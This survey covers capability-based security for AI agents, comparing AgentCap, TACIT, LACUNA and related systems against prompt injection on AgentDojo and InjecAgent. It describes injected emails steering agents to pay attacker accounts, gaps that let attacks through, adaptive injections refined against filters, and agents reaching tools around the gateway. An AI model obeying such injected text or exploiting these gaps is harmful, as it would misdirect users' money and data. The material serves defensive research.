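Confinement means keeping a program from passing on what it receives. The best-known argument that capabilities can't enforce confinement comes from a 1984 paper by Boebert. In its example, a secure system has two levels, and information may flow from low to high but not back. A program at the low level has a capability to write to a low memory segment, and it stores that capability in the segment. A program at the high level is allowed to read the segment, so it gets the capability and can then write secrets there for the low-level program to read.

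Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems distinguish the two, so permission to read data from a segment doesn't let a program extract capabilities from it. If no channel between the levels carries capabilities, the high-level program can't get the capability it needs.

KeyKOS, a capability operating system that Hardy helped to design, used this separation to run untrusted software. Miller and Shapiro explain a simplified version with a calculator. A vendor wants to keep its calculator's code secret, and a customer wants to keep financial figures from the vendor. Both trust a component called a factory. The vendor puts in the code, which comes with no references to anything outside. The customer then has the factory build a working calculator and supplies all its initial references. If none of these leads back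 to the vendor, the calculator has no overt way to send the figures there. It might still leak information through a side effect, such as how long it takes to answer, but Miller and Shapiro set such channels aside.

### When capabilities are only bits

Both replies depend on references that a platform protects. Miller and colleagues agree that the revocation and confinement objections hold for what they call "capabilities as keys", which anyone with a copy can use and pass on. A plain bearer token is one example.

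| Objection | Protected references on one platform | Plain bearer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same as access-control lists | fails | fails: the program still chooses which token to present |
| Impossible to revoke | fails, if the grantor set up a caretaker | holds, unless the service checks an expiry time or a revocation record |
| Impossible to confine | fails for overt channels | holds wherever the holder can send data |

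The confinement problem is harder to fix. An expiry time limits how long a copied token works, and a third-party caveat can require proof that the right user is signed in. The proof-of-possession extension that NIST recommends for OAuth ties the token to a private key, but a holder that wants to share its access can send the key too. Miller concludes that no mechanism can let machines that don't trust each other exchange data without also letting them exchange permissions. A partial exception is a capability tied to a physical wire, because a program can't send someone else the ability to transmit on that wire.

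An agent's tokens are safer outside the text its model reads, because a prompt injection could cause the model to copy any token it sees into an email. The runtime could instead keep the tokens in a list and show the model only their positions, as Dennis and Van Horn's operating system did with programs. A hijacked model could still misuse a capability through the runtime, but if it sent the capability's position to a stranger, the stranger could not use the capability.

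### What the working systems showed

KeyKOS showed that an entire operating system could run on capabilities. Hardy recalls that its designers expected capabilities to take up most of the machine's storage. Instead, capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, and performance was excellent. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, so his account is not independent.

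Its successor, EROS, was a research system. Miller and colleagues report that both systems cached the results of passing through chains of caretakers, which removed much of the overhead of revocable access. In 2000 Shapiro and Weber published a formal proof that the EROS confinement mechanism works. The seL4 kernel, a small operating-system core, also controls access with capabilities. Its developers went further in 2009, completing a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification.

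None of these displaced the operating systems that most people use. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, judged earlier capability systems excellent but said they had "too high a barrier to entry". Ordinary applications are written to open files by name and to run with all the user's access. To run them on a pure capability system, somebody has to rewrite them or provide an environment that imitates the old one.

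Advocates also blame the profession for resisting capabilities. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes some of the resistance to academic tribalism and to engineers' dislike of being told that they do everything wrong. The 2003 Usenix Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, according to *Notice of New Thread*, a mailing-list message by Miller (2003). The cost of replacing existing software seems the better explanation, since it would have held back even a design that everyone admired.

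The parts of capability-based security that did spread fit into existing systems. Unix already has something close to a capability in the file descriptor, an open connection that lets a program such as `cat` use a file without knowing its name. Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google presented in 2010, builds on file descriptors and later became part of the FreeBSD operating system. A program opens the files it needs, then enters a mode in which it can no longer open others by their global names. An attacker who takes over the program after that gets only the descriptors it holds. Programmers still have to adapt each application, but they can do so one at a time. Hardy, however, had warned that systems mixing capabilities with older mechanisms sometimes got the worst of both, and he wanted capabilities to be the foundation.

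Macaroons were meant to be easy to adopt, but they have struggled too. In the slides *Macaroons*, Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them the lack of a standard and a main software library that few people like.

### Why agents strengthen the argument

The strongest classical argument for capabilities, made in *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005), is that nobody knows how much authority a program needs until someone asks it to do something. An administrator who sets up a sandbox beforehand has to allow for every request the program might receive, or the program will keep interrupting the user for permission. The paper proposes granting authority "just-in-time", as part of each request, instead of "just-in-case".

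A desktop program such as Solitaire needs to draw in its window, respond to the player and save a score. A careful administrator could list those needs in advance, so the case for granting the program rights at run time is partly convenience. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. It may need the calendar for one request and the payroll system for the next, and which payroll files it needs may depend on what it finds in the calendar. NIST's worry that an agent's actions are hard to predict at deployment is therefore an argument against standing access in particular. When the work is less predictable, a standing grant has to cover more, and any one task leaves a larger share of it unused.

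Unused access is also more dangerous in an agent than in an ordinary program. Solitaire has the user's full authority on a typical computer, but its code never uses most of it unless an attacker finds a bug. An agent can use any of its tools in response to a sentence in an email. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security software company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

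The invoice assistant from the previous section had the same account, role and network route on Monday, when the user wanted bills paid, and on Tuesday, when the user wanted only a summary. With capabilities, Monday's request would carry the right to make particular payments, and Tuesday's would carry the right to read one folder. A malicious email on Tuesday could still cause the model to request a payment, but the finance sub-agent could not make it, because the request would come without a capability and the sub-agent would have none of its own.

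It is harder to derive capabilities from a request like "Pay this week's invoices" than from a shell command. When a user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command identifies both files, and the shell can open exactly those two. The invoice request identifies no payee or amount. Something has to turn it into capabilities for specific payments, and the information needed to do that is in the same inbox as the malicious email. If the model that reads the inbox also decides which capabilities to request, the attacker can try to influence that decision.

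## How a capability is issued, checked and passed on while an agent runs

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, of Virginia Tech, designed AgentCap assuming that a malicious email can influence which capabilities the model requests. The model may propose any tool call, but software outside the model decides whether the call receives a capability. AgentCap is a working system that combines short-lived signed tokens, attenuation and revocation, and they tested it on two public collections of attacks.

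### From the model's proposal to the tool

AgentCap puts three components between the model and its tools. A wrapper receives the model's tool calls, a policy engine decides whether to issue a capability for each one, and a gateway checks the capability before the call goes through. A call takes this route:

1. The model proposes a tool call with its arguments and declares an intent, which it picks from a fixed list of purposes such as `pay_bill`.
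2. The wrapper passes the proposal to the policy engine, which tests it against seven conditions.
3. If any condition fails, the engine denies the call and logs the reason. The agent also gets the reason and can try another way to do the task.
4. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for the call.
5. The gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the MCP server that runs the tool.

The application's developer writes the rules beforehand in a small policy language. Its main element is the grant, which describes one capability and the conditions for getting it. The published banking policy has a grant called `send_money`, with nine lines:

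| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `action: write` | The call changes something, so rules about write access apply to it. |
| `resource: "bank_account/transfers"` | The capability covers transfers from the bank account and nothing else. |
| `intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]` | The model must declare one of these two purposes. |
| `trust: >= 0.8` | The agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, must be at least 0.8. |
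| `requires: [get_balance]` | The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance. |
| `ttl: 30s` | The token expires after 30 seconds. |
| `budget: 1` | The token allows one call. |
| `deny_groups: [financial_write]` | The capability belongs to a group that other rules can forbid an agent to combine with certain others. |
| `bound_params: [recipient]` | The recipient must have support from a source that the policy trusts. |

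The policy engine checks the seven conditions in this order:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which here means shutting it out after repeated suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool matches a capability in the catalogue.
3. Every protected argument, such as the recipient, has an acceptable source.
4. The declared intent is on the grant's list.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
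6. The agent holds a valid token, from the same session, for each prerequisite.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The third condition is the main defence against prompt injection. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and selected fields that the application maintains. Other sources, such as email text, are untrusted. AgentCap records which sources each value came from and rejects a protected argument if it appears only in untrusted ones. An account number in an email is still acceptable if the user also typed it.

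The intent check is weaker, because the model supplies the intent and a hijacked model can declare `pay_bill` as easily as an uncompromised one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this. They use the declaration only to tie the token to one of the purposes that the policy allows, so that an agent can't reuse the token for another. A hijacked model can also easily meet the prerequisite by requesting the balance first.

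### The token and the gateway

The signed token has thirteen fields. The most important ones identify the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, and set the expiry time and number of calls. Others record the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token and point to the log entry for the decision, so an investigator can trace a payment back to the rule that allowed it.

The engine signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature without contacting the engine. This differs from a macaroon, which only the issuing service can verify.

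A signature can't show whether a token is still good, so the gateway also checks that:

- the token has not expired and nobody has revoked it;
- some of its budget remains;
- the agent presenting it is the one it names;
- the call matches the token's action and resource.

A stranger who got a copy of the token would therefore have trouble using it. Short lifetimes and small budgets alone give much less protection, because they apply equally to legitimate and malicious calls. In one of the developers' own test scenarios, a simpler system with only those two limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls.

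None of the token's thirteen fields records the tool's arguments, so although the engine checks the recipient before it signs, the token would be valid for a payment to anyone. The protection therefore depends on the wrapper sending exactly the call that the engine checked. AgentCap assumes that the wrapper, the engine, the gateway and the signing keys can be trusted.

### Monday's bills and Tuesday's summary

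On Tuesday, the user of the invoice assistant wants only a summary. A stranger has sent an email requesting payment to an unfamiliar account, and the hijacked model proposes a `send_money` call with the intent `pay_bill`. The call passes the first two conditions but fails the third because the account number appears only in the email. The engine issues no token, so the bank never receives the request.

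The result should be the same if the model sends the payment request to the finance sub-agent. The sub-agent needs its own token, which a message from another agent doesn't supply. But the policy has to treat such messages as untrusted, or the attacker's account number could become acceptable just because the assistant passed it on.

Monday's task is harder because the user wants the week's invoices paid, and the suppliers' account numbers are in the emails too. The same check would reject legitimate invoices unless the numbers also appear somewhere trusted. The policy's author could solve this by trusting the account field in the company's supplier register. The agent could then pay registered suppliers, and a person would have to add new ones.

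This is similar to the bank's list of approved payees, and it wouldn't stop the agent from paying a repeated invoice twice either. The grant protects the recipient but not the amount, so an email could also raise the amount. The developer could add the amount to the protected arguments, but then every legitimate amount would need a trusted source as well, such as a purchase order.

The policy is also the same on both days. If Tuesday's malicious email names a registered supplier, the payment can satisfy all seven conditions even though the user asked for a summary. AgentCap checks whether the company's rules permit such a payment, but it doesn't derive the right to pay from the user's request, so it falls short of the classical ideal of granting authority with each request.

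*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of paying a bill from a file, where the user names the action but leaves details such as the payee to outside content. The paper describes loosely specified requests as typical, because people use agents to avoid spelling out every detail. This case, which is awkward for AgentCap's recipient check, is therefore common.

### Passing a capability to another agent

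An agent can delegate a capability to another agent in the same session. Each token that allows this has a depth, which is the number of further times that agents may pass the capability on. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry time *e* and depth *d*, and the child token has the same letters with a prime, the child is valid only if:

*a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*.

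Suppose the invoice assistant may read the invoices folder ten times before 12:01:00, and passes this capability down a chain of three sub-agents:

| Holder | Calls | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | 10 | 12:01:00 | 3 |
| Search sub-agent | 6 | 12:01:00 | 2 |
| Extraction sub-agent | 6 | 12:00:40 | 1 |
| Currency sub-agent | 2 | 12:00:40 | 0 |

The action and resource stay the same at each step, while the depth always falls. The number of calls can stay the same or fall, and the expiry time can stay the same or move earlier. The currency sub-agent therefore can't get more than the invoice assistant had, and it can't pass the capability on because no depth remains. If the extraction sub-agent tried to give the currency sub-agent eight calls, AgentCap would reject the token as malformed.

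The agent that delegates a capability signs the new token. When the currency sub-agent makes a call, the gateway works back through the chain of tokens, checking each one's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it. It then checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. The gateway repeats these checks on every call, which avoids the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in relying on remembered results. Revoking the invoice assistant's token also disables every token derived from it, much as switching off a caretaker does.

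The policy must also allow delegation between the types of agent involved. The published example lets a "supervisor" delegate to a "worker" and caps the delegation depth at three. For a worker to delegate to a different type of agent, the policy needs another rule.

AgentCap's attenuation is less flexible than a macaroon's. The resource must stay the same, so an agent with a token for a whole mailbox can't delegate access to just one folder. The agent can only reduce the budget, lifetime and depth, or add a limit on the sequence of actions.

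The rule also compares a child only with its parent. On its own, it would let an agent with ten calls give ten to each of two sub-agents, for a total of twenty. To keep the total at ten, the gateway would have to count each sub-agent's calls against the parent's budget as well.

### The trust score

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default. An anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. Anomalies include any denial by the policy engine and any completed call that the surrounding application labels as suspicious. Three in a row have these effects:

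| Anomalies | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | The agent can get a payment token. |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | It keeps its tokens but can't get a new one for payments. |
| 2 | 0.56 × 0.7 = 0.392 | AgentCap revokes its write capabilities. |
| 3 | 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274 | AgentCap revokes all its capabilities and sandboxes it. |

The second row follows from the `send_money` grant, which requires a score of at least 0.8. A single denial therefore stops the agent from starting new payments, even though AgentCap has not yet revoked anything.

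The score recovers slowly because each normal outcome raises it only from *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. With these settings, a stranger could block Monday's payments by sending an email that provokes one payment request that is bound to fail. The attacker would gain no money, but the suppliers would go unpaid until the score recovered or somebody intervened.

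Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, decay, recovery and thresholds. Depending on the settings, AgentCap sandboxed the agent after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded. A developer could choose gentler settings or a lower threshold for payments, but either change would give a hijacked agent more attempts.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

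Both public tests put an attacker's instructions in text that the agent reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has tools that change the simulation, and it may need to call many of them to finish a task. One banking task is to pay the bill in a particular file, and one of the attacker's goals is to get the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

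AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attackers' goals. The original version had 97 tasks and 629 pairs, and the later version that AgentCap's developers used has the same number of tasks but 949 pairs. AgentDojo measures the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. A fixed program computes these measures, partly by inspecting the state of the simulation. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

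*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler design, combining 17 user requests with 62 malicious instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case begins after a tool has returned the malicious text, and the test records what the agent does next. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the instructions aim to cause direct harm, such as by unlocking the user's front door. The other 32 aim to steal data, and they count as successful only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker.

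InjecAgent did not originally measure whether the agent finished the user's task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao added 51 attack-free cases built from the same 17 requests.

### AgentCap's results

They ran both tests with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, each with and without AgentCap:

| Test and model | Attack success without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack | Drop in tasks completed without an attack |
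|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

AgentCap greatly reduces attack success. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, about 433 of the 949 attacks succeeded without AgentCap, and about 48 succeeded with it. In attack-free runs, the loss of utility amounts to three and seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and two and one of InjecAgent's 51. AgentCap loses these tasks because it refuses a call whenever a prerequisite is missing, a combination is forbidden or a protected argument lacks trusted support, even if the call is harmless.

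AgentCap's developers also compared it with Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the system reduced attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. In the rerun, which restored two attacker goals that Progent's released code leaves out, Progent's attack success matched AgentCap's. But Progent completed fewer tasks: 68.04% against AgentCap's 78.35% without an attack, and 59.64% against 74.88% under attack.

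Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the difference to Progent's generated rules, which often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. But the comparison is uneven, because people wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the descriptions of the test's user tasks, while Progent had to generate its rules automatically as the agent ran.

The checks add almost no delay. Over 10,000 repetitions, issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, verifying one took 79.9, and verifying a three-level delegation chain took 151.4. A language model typically needs at least half a second to respond, which is thousands of times longer. The time people spend writing policies and dealing with mistaken denials is probably a larger burden in practice.

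### Why zero is not a guarantee

The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to make the agent write specific text to the user, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to block. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect, such as the amount in the `send_money` grant. In the third group, the argument was protected, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy's author had not labelled as untrusted.

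Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed each policy before the runs and did not change it in response to the results, so the gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were probably still there with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 seems not to have proposed the calls that would have exploited them, and it also resisted more attacks than GPT-4o without AgentCap. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore result from both the model and the policy, and attacks could succeed through the same gaps with another model.

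A company that adopts AgentCap also has to write its own policies. It must list every tool with its purposes, decide which arguments need protection and label the fields in each tool's output. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions before deployment. In an example policy for customer service, the program found two conflicting rules that prevented any agent from obtaining the capability to delete a customer. But it can't check whether the policy's writer was right to trust a source. For example, if outsiders can edit the supplier register, the recipient check will accept the account numbers they enter.

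Each figure in the evaluation also comes from a single run, so some of the small differences in utility may be chance. OpenAI has since released successors to both models, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning effort set to none, so the results are weak evidence of how a more capable agent would respond to a denial.

The most important weakness is that nobody adapted the attacks to AgentCap, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) also reached 0% attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using only a second language model that rewrote the tools' output to remove suspicious instructions. When they tried better-disguised injections, including some that an attacking model refined against the filter, attack success on the Slack tasks rose to 30%.

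They also found faults in the tests. Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Correcting such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. They recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent's figures, partly because the original test can't measure how much a defence reduces utility.

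AgentCap may do better than a filter against adaptive attackers. Ma and colleagues tested ten other defences and found that tests with fixed attacks often overstated the protection, but that controls on tool calls and data flows generally held up better than filters. Making an email more persuasive doesn't change where an account number came from, so an adaptive attacker would instead look for unprotected tool-call arguments, unlabelled fields, or trusted sources that outsiders can influence. The published tests of AgentCap did not include such a search.

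All of this depends on the agent reaching its tools only through the gateway. Prakash (2026), who proposes a similar signed token for MCP and for delegation between agents, reports a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. An agent that can run its own code and connect directly to such a server doesn't need a token. A company that uses AgentCap therefore still needs network rules or a sandbox to block direct connections.

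### Other ways to build the capability

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a capability with only five parts:

*c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)*

Here *t* is the tool, *params* is the set of permitted arguments, *scope* is read, write or execute, *ttl* is the lifetime and *σ* is the issuer's signature. Before each call, the system checks that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments are permitted, that the operation is within scope and that the capability has not expired.

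This capability includes the arguments but no budget, declared intent or session. A capability for Monday's invoices could specify the supplier's account and the exact amount, which would make it useless for any other payment. AgentCap's token can't do this. However, somebody has to know the right arguments when the capability is issued, and the definition doesn't specify where they should come from. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented or tested their framework, so there are no attack figures to compare with AgentCap's.

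*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a more ambitious design for agents that keep running and change over time. Such an agent might write itself a new tool, load a package of instructions or start another agent. The design separates what the model can see from what it may do. Adding a tool to the tool menu lets the agent make new kinds of request but grants no new access to existing files, accounts or services. A separate check covers where information may flow.

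An operation in Agent libOS needs a capability that covers both the resource and the operation. If the operator has set a ceiling for the task, the operation must also stay within it. For example, a broad capability for the bank account could exist on both Monday and Tuesday, while a ceiling for Tuesday's summary ruled out payments. Such ceilings come closer to granting rights for each request than AgentCap's fixed policy does, although a person or trusted program still has to set them. A user's approval can't make up for a missing capability. An agent that delegates a capability can narrow it but not widen it.

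Agent libOS also handles interrupted calls. For example, before asking a bank to make a payment, the runtime reserves the capability's single use. If the connection then fails and the runtime can't tell whether the money went out, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the payment automatically. This keeps a capability for one payment from causing two.

Zhang tested the runtime with 33 scripted tasks. It carried out 119 operations, none of them unauthorised, and did not refuse any that the tasks permitted. A simple wrapper that ran the tools directly carried out 20 unauthorised operations out of 29. When Zhang removed the rule that limits what a new agent inherits from its parent, one unauthorised operation got through. When Zhang removed one of the approval checks, none got through, so this test gives no evidence that the check is necessary.

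The scripts show how the runtime handles particular requests, but not what a hijacked model might request. Zhang also ran 12 longer workflows with a real model. All met the safety and utility criteria, but they used only one model configuration.

Like AgentCap, Agent libOS controls only what passes through it. Its Git tools, for example, offer a fixed set of operations on a code repository and check each one. But if the agent also has permission to run ordinary programs, one of those programs can call Git directly with the user's full rights. Zhang advises anyone who can't accept that risk to run such programs in stronger isolation.

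## How types can limit what an agent's program may do

Agents increasingly act by writing programs, and checks on individual tool calls don't fully cover what those programs do. An agent that has to total fifty invoices can write a few lines of code that open each file and add up the amounts, which takes less computation than passing every invoice back through the model. Several research groups want to use this practice to make agents safer. The agent would write its actions as programs in a strict language, and other software would establish what each program could do before running it.

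### Types and type checking

A program keeps values under names, called variables, and passes them to functions, which are named pieces of code that take some values and return another. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of invoices. In a typed language, a function declares the types it takes and returns:

```
def pay(account: AccountNumber, pounds: Int): Receipt
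```

Here `pay` takes an account number and a whole number of pounds, and returns a receipt. A compiler translates the program into a form the computer can run, and checks every use of a function as it does so. If a line gives `pay` a date instead of an account number, the compiler reports an error and the program never starts. The check covers all the code, including rarely run lines that a tester could easily miss.

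Ordinary types describe the values that code produces but not what else the code does. In most languages, a function that takes a text and returns its length would have the same type even if it also sent the text to a website. The systems below use richer types that record such effects. They give the agent typed capabilities. The programmer declares which operations, arguments or data uses each capability permits, in a form that a machine checks.

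### A file capability that cannot escape

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built TACIT at EPFL around Scala, which Odersky created, and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Any agent that works with MCP can use TACIT. The agent sends Scala code as a tool call, and TACIT runs the code only if the compiler accepts it. Otherwise the agent gets the error message and can try again. The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library, which supplies capabilities as ordinary program variables.

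The compiler accepts this program, which reads one invoice:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
  fs.access("march.txt").read()
}
```

The first line requests access to the invoices folder. The library creates a capability, which the program names `fs` and can use only between the braces. The second line uses `fs` to read a file, and the result is plain text.

The next program differs by a few characters, and the compiler rejects it:

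```
val readLater = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
}
readLater()
```

The symbols `() =>` create a function that reads the file whenever it is called. The program stores this function as `readLater` and calls it after the closing brace, when the program's access to the folder should have ended. If the compiler allowed this, the agent could keep using the function to read the file indefinitely.

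Scala catches the problem through capture checking, which records in a value's type the capabilities that the value can use. The full type of the stored function is `() ->{fs} String`, which means it takes no arguments, returns text and uses `fs`. The list in braces is the capture set. `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the type of `readLater` can't mention it, and the compiler rejects the program. Scala's official *Tracked Capabilities Overview* has a similar example in which a program tries to keep a logging tool after the log file has closed.

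A caretaker, the intermediary from the classical designs, achieves something similar by switching off access while the program runs. Capture checking happens before the program runs and rejects any program that tries to keep the access.

The compiler can't check everything in advance, however. If the program uses `fs` to request a file in the payroll folder, the request has the right type, because a file name is just text. TACIT's library checks whether the named file is in the permitted folder when the program makes the request, and stops the program if it isn't.

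### Data that the agent can process but not read

Odersky and colleagues consider an agent that has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent's model runs on another company's computers, so the agent would disclose the contracts just by reading them. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it has to let the agent open the contracts and contact its model. Both operations are legitimate, but passing data from the first to the second leaks it.

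TACIT's answer is a wrapper type called `Classified`. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets the text inside a wrapper that it can't open. It can only pass the wrapper a function, through an operation called `map`, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result again. The function must be pure, which means that its capture set is empty. Suppose `secret` is a wrapped text and `file` is a capability to an ordinary file:

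```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)
secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })
```

The first line changes the hidden text to capitals, and the compiler accepts it. The second would copy the text into the ordinary file, but the compiler rejects it because its function uses `file` and so isn't pure. The same rule prevents the function from printing the text or sending it over the network. The rest of the program can still have effects, since only the function that handles the secret has to be pure.

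Capitalising text is not enough to summarise a contract, so TACIT also lets programs send wrapped text to a second, trusted model, typically on the user's own machine. This model has no tools, and its answer comes back wrapped. If the program prints the answer, the user sees the summary and the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

The invoice assistant could work this way too. Its main model would write a program that has the trusted model summarise the inbox, and would not read any of the emails itself. A stranger's instruction to pay a bill would reach only a model that can't pay anyone, though the instruction could still distort the summary.

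### What TACIT's tests measured

For the main security test, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required the secrets, and paired each with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages, and others contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker and asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone with a right to them. The researchers ran each trial once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

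| Model and measure | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: no leak under injection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: no leak to a malicious user | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5: no leak under injection | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5: no leak to a malicious user | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
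| MiniMax M2.5: ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The differences between models in the last column support the case for types. With the wrapper, the choice of model made no difference to security. Without it, the secrets' safety depended on the model's training, and MiniMax M2.5 revealed them to most of the malicious users.

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the implementation works, since the wrapper keeps the secrets out of the text that the agent's model receives. The test checked only for secrets in the agent's output, so it would not have counted a deleted file or a fraudulent payment as a failure. Sonnet's higher utility with the wrapper may only reflect how the test was set up. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

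AgentDojo also covers harmful actions. With two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, TACIT blocked every attack but one, in which the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's recommendation. The agent had booked the right hotel, so this was hardly a failure of the types. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to that of CaMeL, a defence that tracks data while a program runs. But with o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%.

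### Whether models can write such code

Models are trained on far less Scala with capture checking than ordinary tool calls, so strict typing could make agents worse at their tasks. Odersky and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Three models did the same tasks with ordinary tool calls and with typed Scala functions, ten times each. All three scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. The researchers suggest that the typed results and the compiler's error messages gave the models clearer information.

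The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs, depending on the model and the task, and one or two retries were usually enough. Common mistakes, such as mishandling the dollar sign in a price, had nothing to do with security. On 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs.

A later system from the same laboratory, described in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), had more trouble. On four sets of customer-service tasks, 392 in all, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with typed code and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls this "on par", but the difference is about 55 more failed tasks. On the shop tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's programs, whereas no model in TACIT's tests needed retries for more than 1.6%. The two studies used different models, and their agents used code differently,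 so the results don't isolate the effect of types. They show that good performance in one typed system doesn't automatically carry over to another.

### Permissions from the surrounding program

LACUNA gives the model a larger role. A developer writes a program and leaves gaps in it, each with a task in plain English and the type of result needed. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there.

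Every point in a program has a scope, the set of variables and functions that code at that point can use. In LACUNA, the scope at the gap is the agent's permission set. If the scope includes a capability to read the invoices folder but none for the network, the model can write code that reads invoices but not code that uploads them. The developer doesn't need a separate policy file and can grant different access at each gap by choosing where to place the gap. The same rule applies to any further gaps in the model's code.

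The compiler accepts or rejects the code for a gap as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new figure. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence instead of a number. Many agent systems would run the first line and fail on the second, leaving the balance at 50, and a second attempt might subtract another 50. In LACUNA, the type error on the second line stops the first from running, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

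This protection covers type errors but not failures that occur later. If accepted code makes a payment and then loses its network connection, the payment has still gone out.

On AgentDojo, with the same two models as TACIT, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task legitimately needs. The protection depends on how tightly the developer sets the scope.

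### Joining types to checks at run time

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, propose something similar for Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows whether it can have effects. They describe a public calculator that asks an agent for a result of type `Int`, a whole number. A visitor might ask the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. The compiler would reject code that did this, because code that deletes files has a different type from code that only computes a number.

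For agents that need some effects, the developer defines a type that allows only those. For example, one agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching entries from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but an entry it makes up has the wrong type. In 100 tasks, this agent wrote 925 citations, and none had a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

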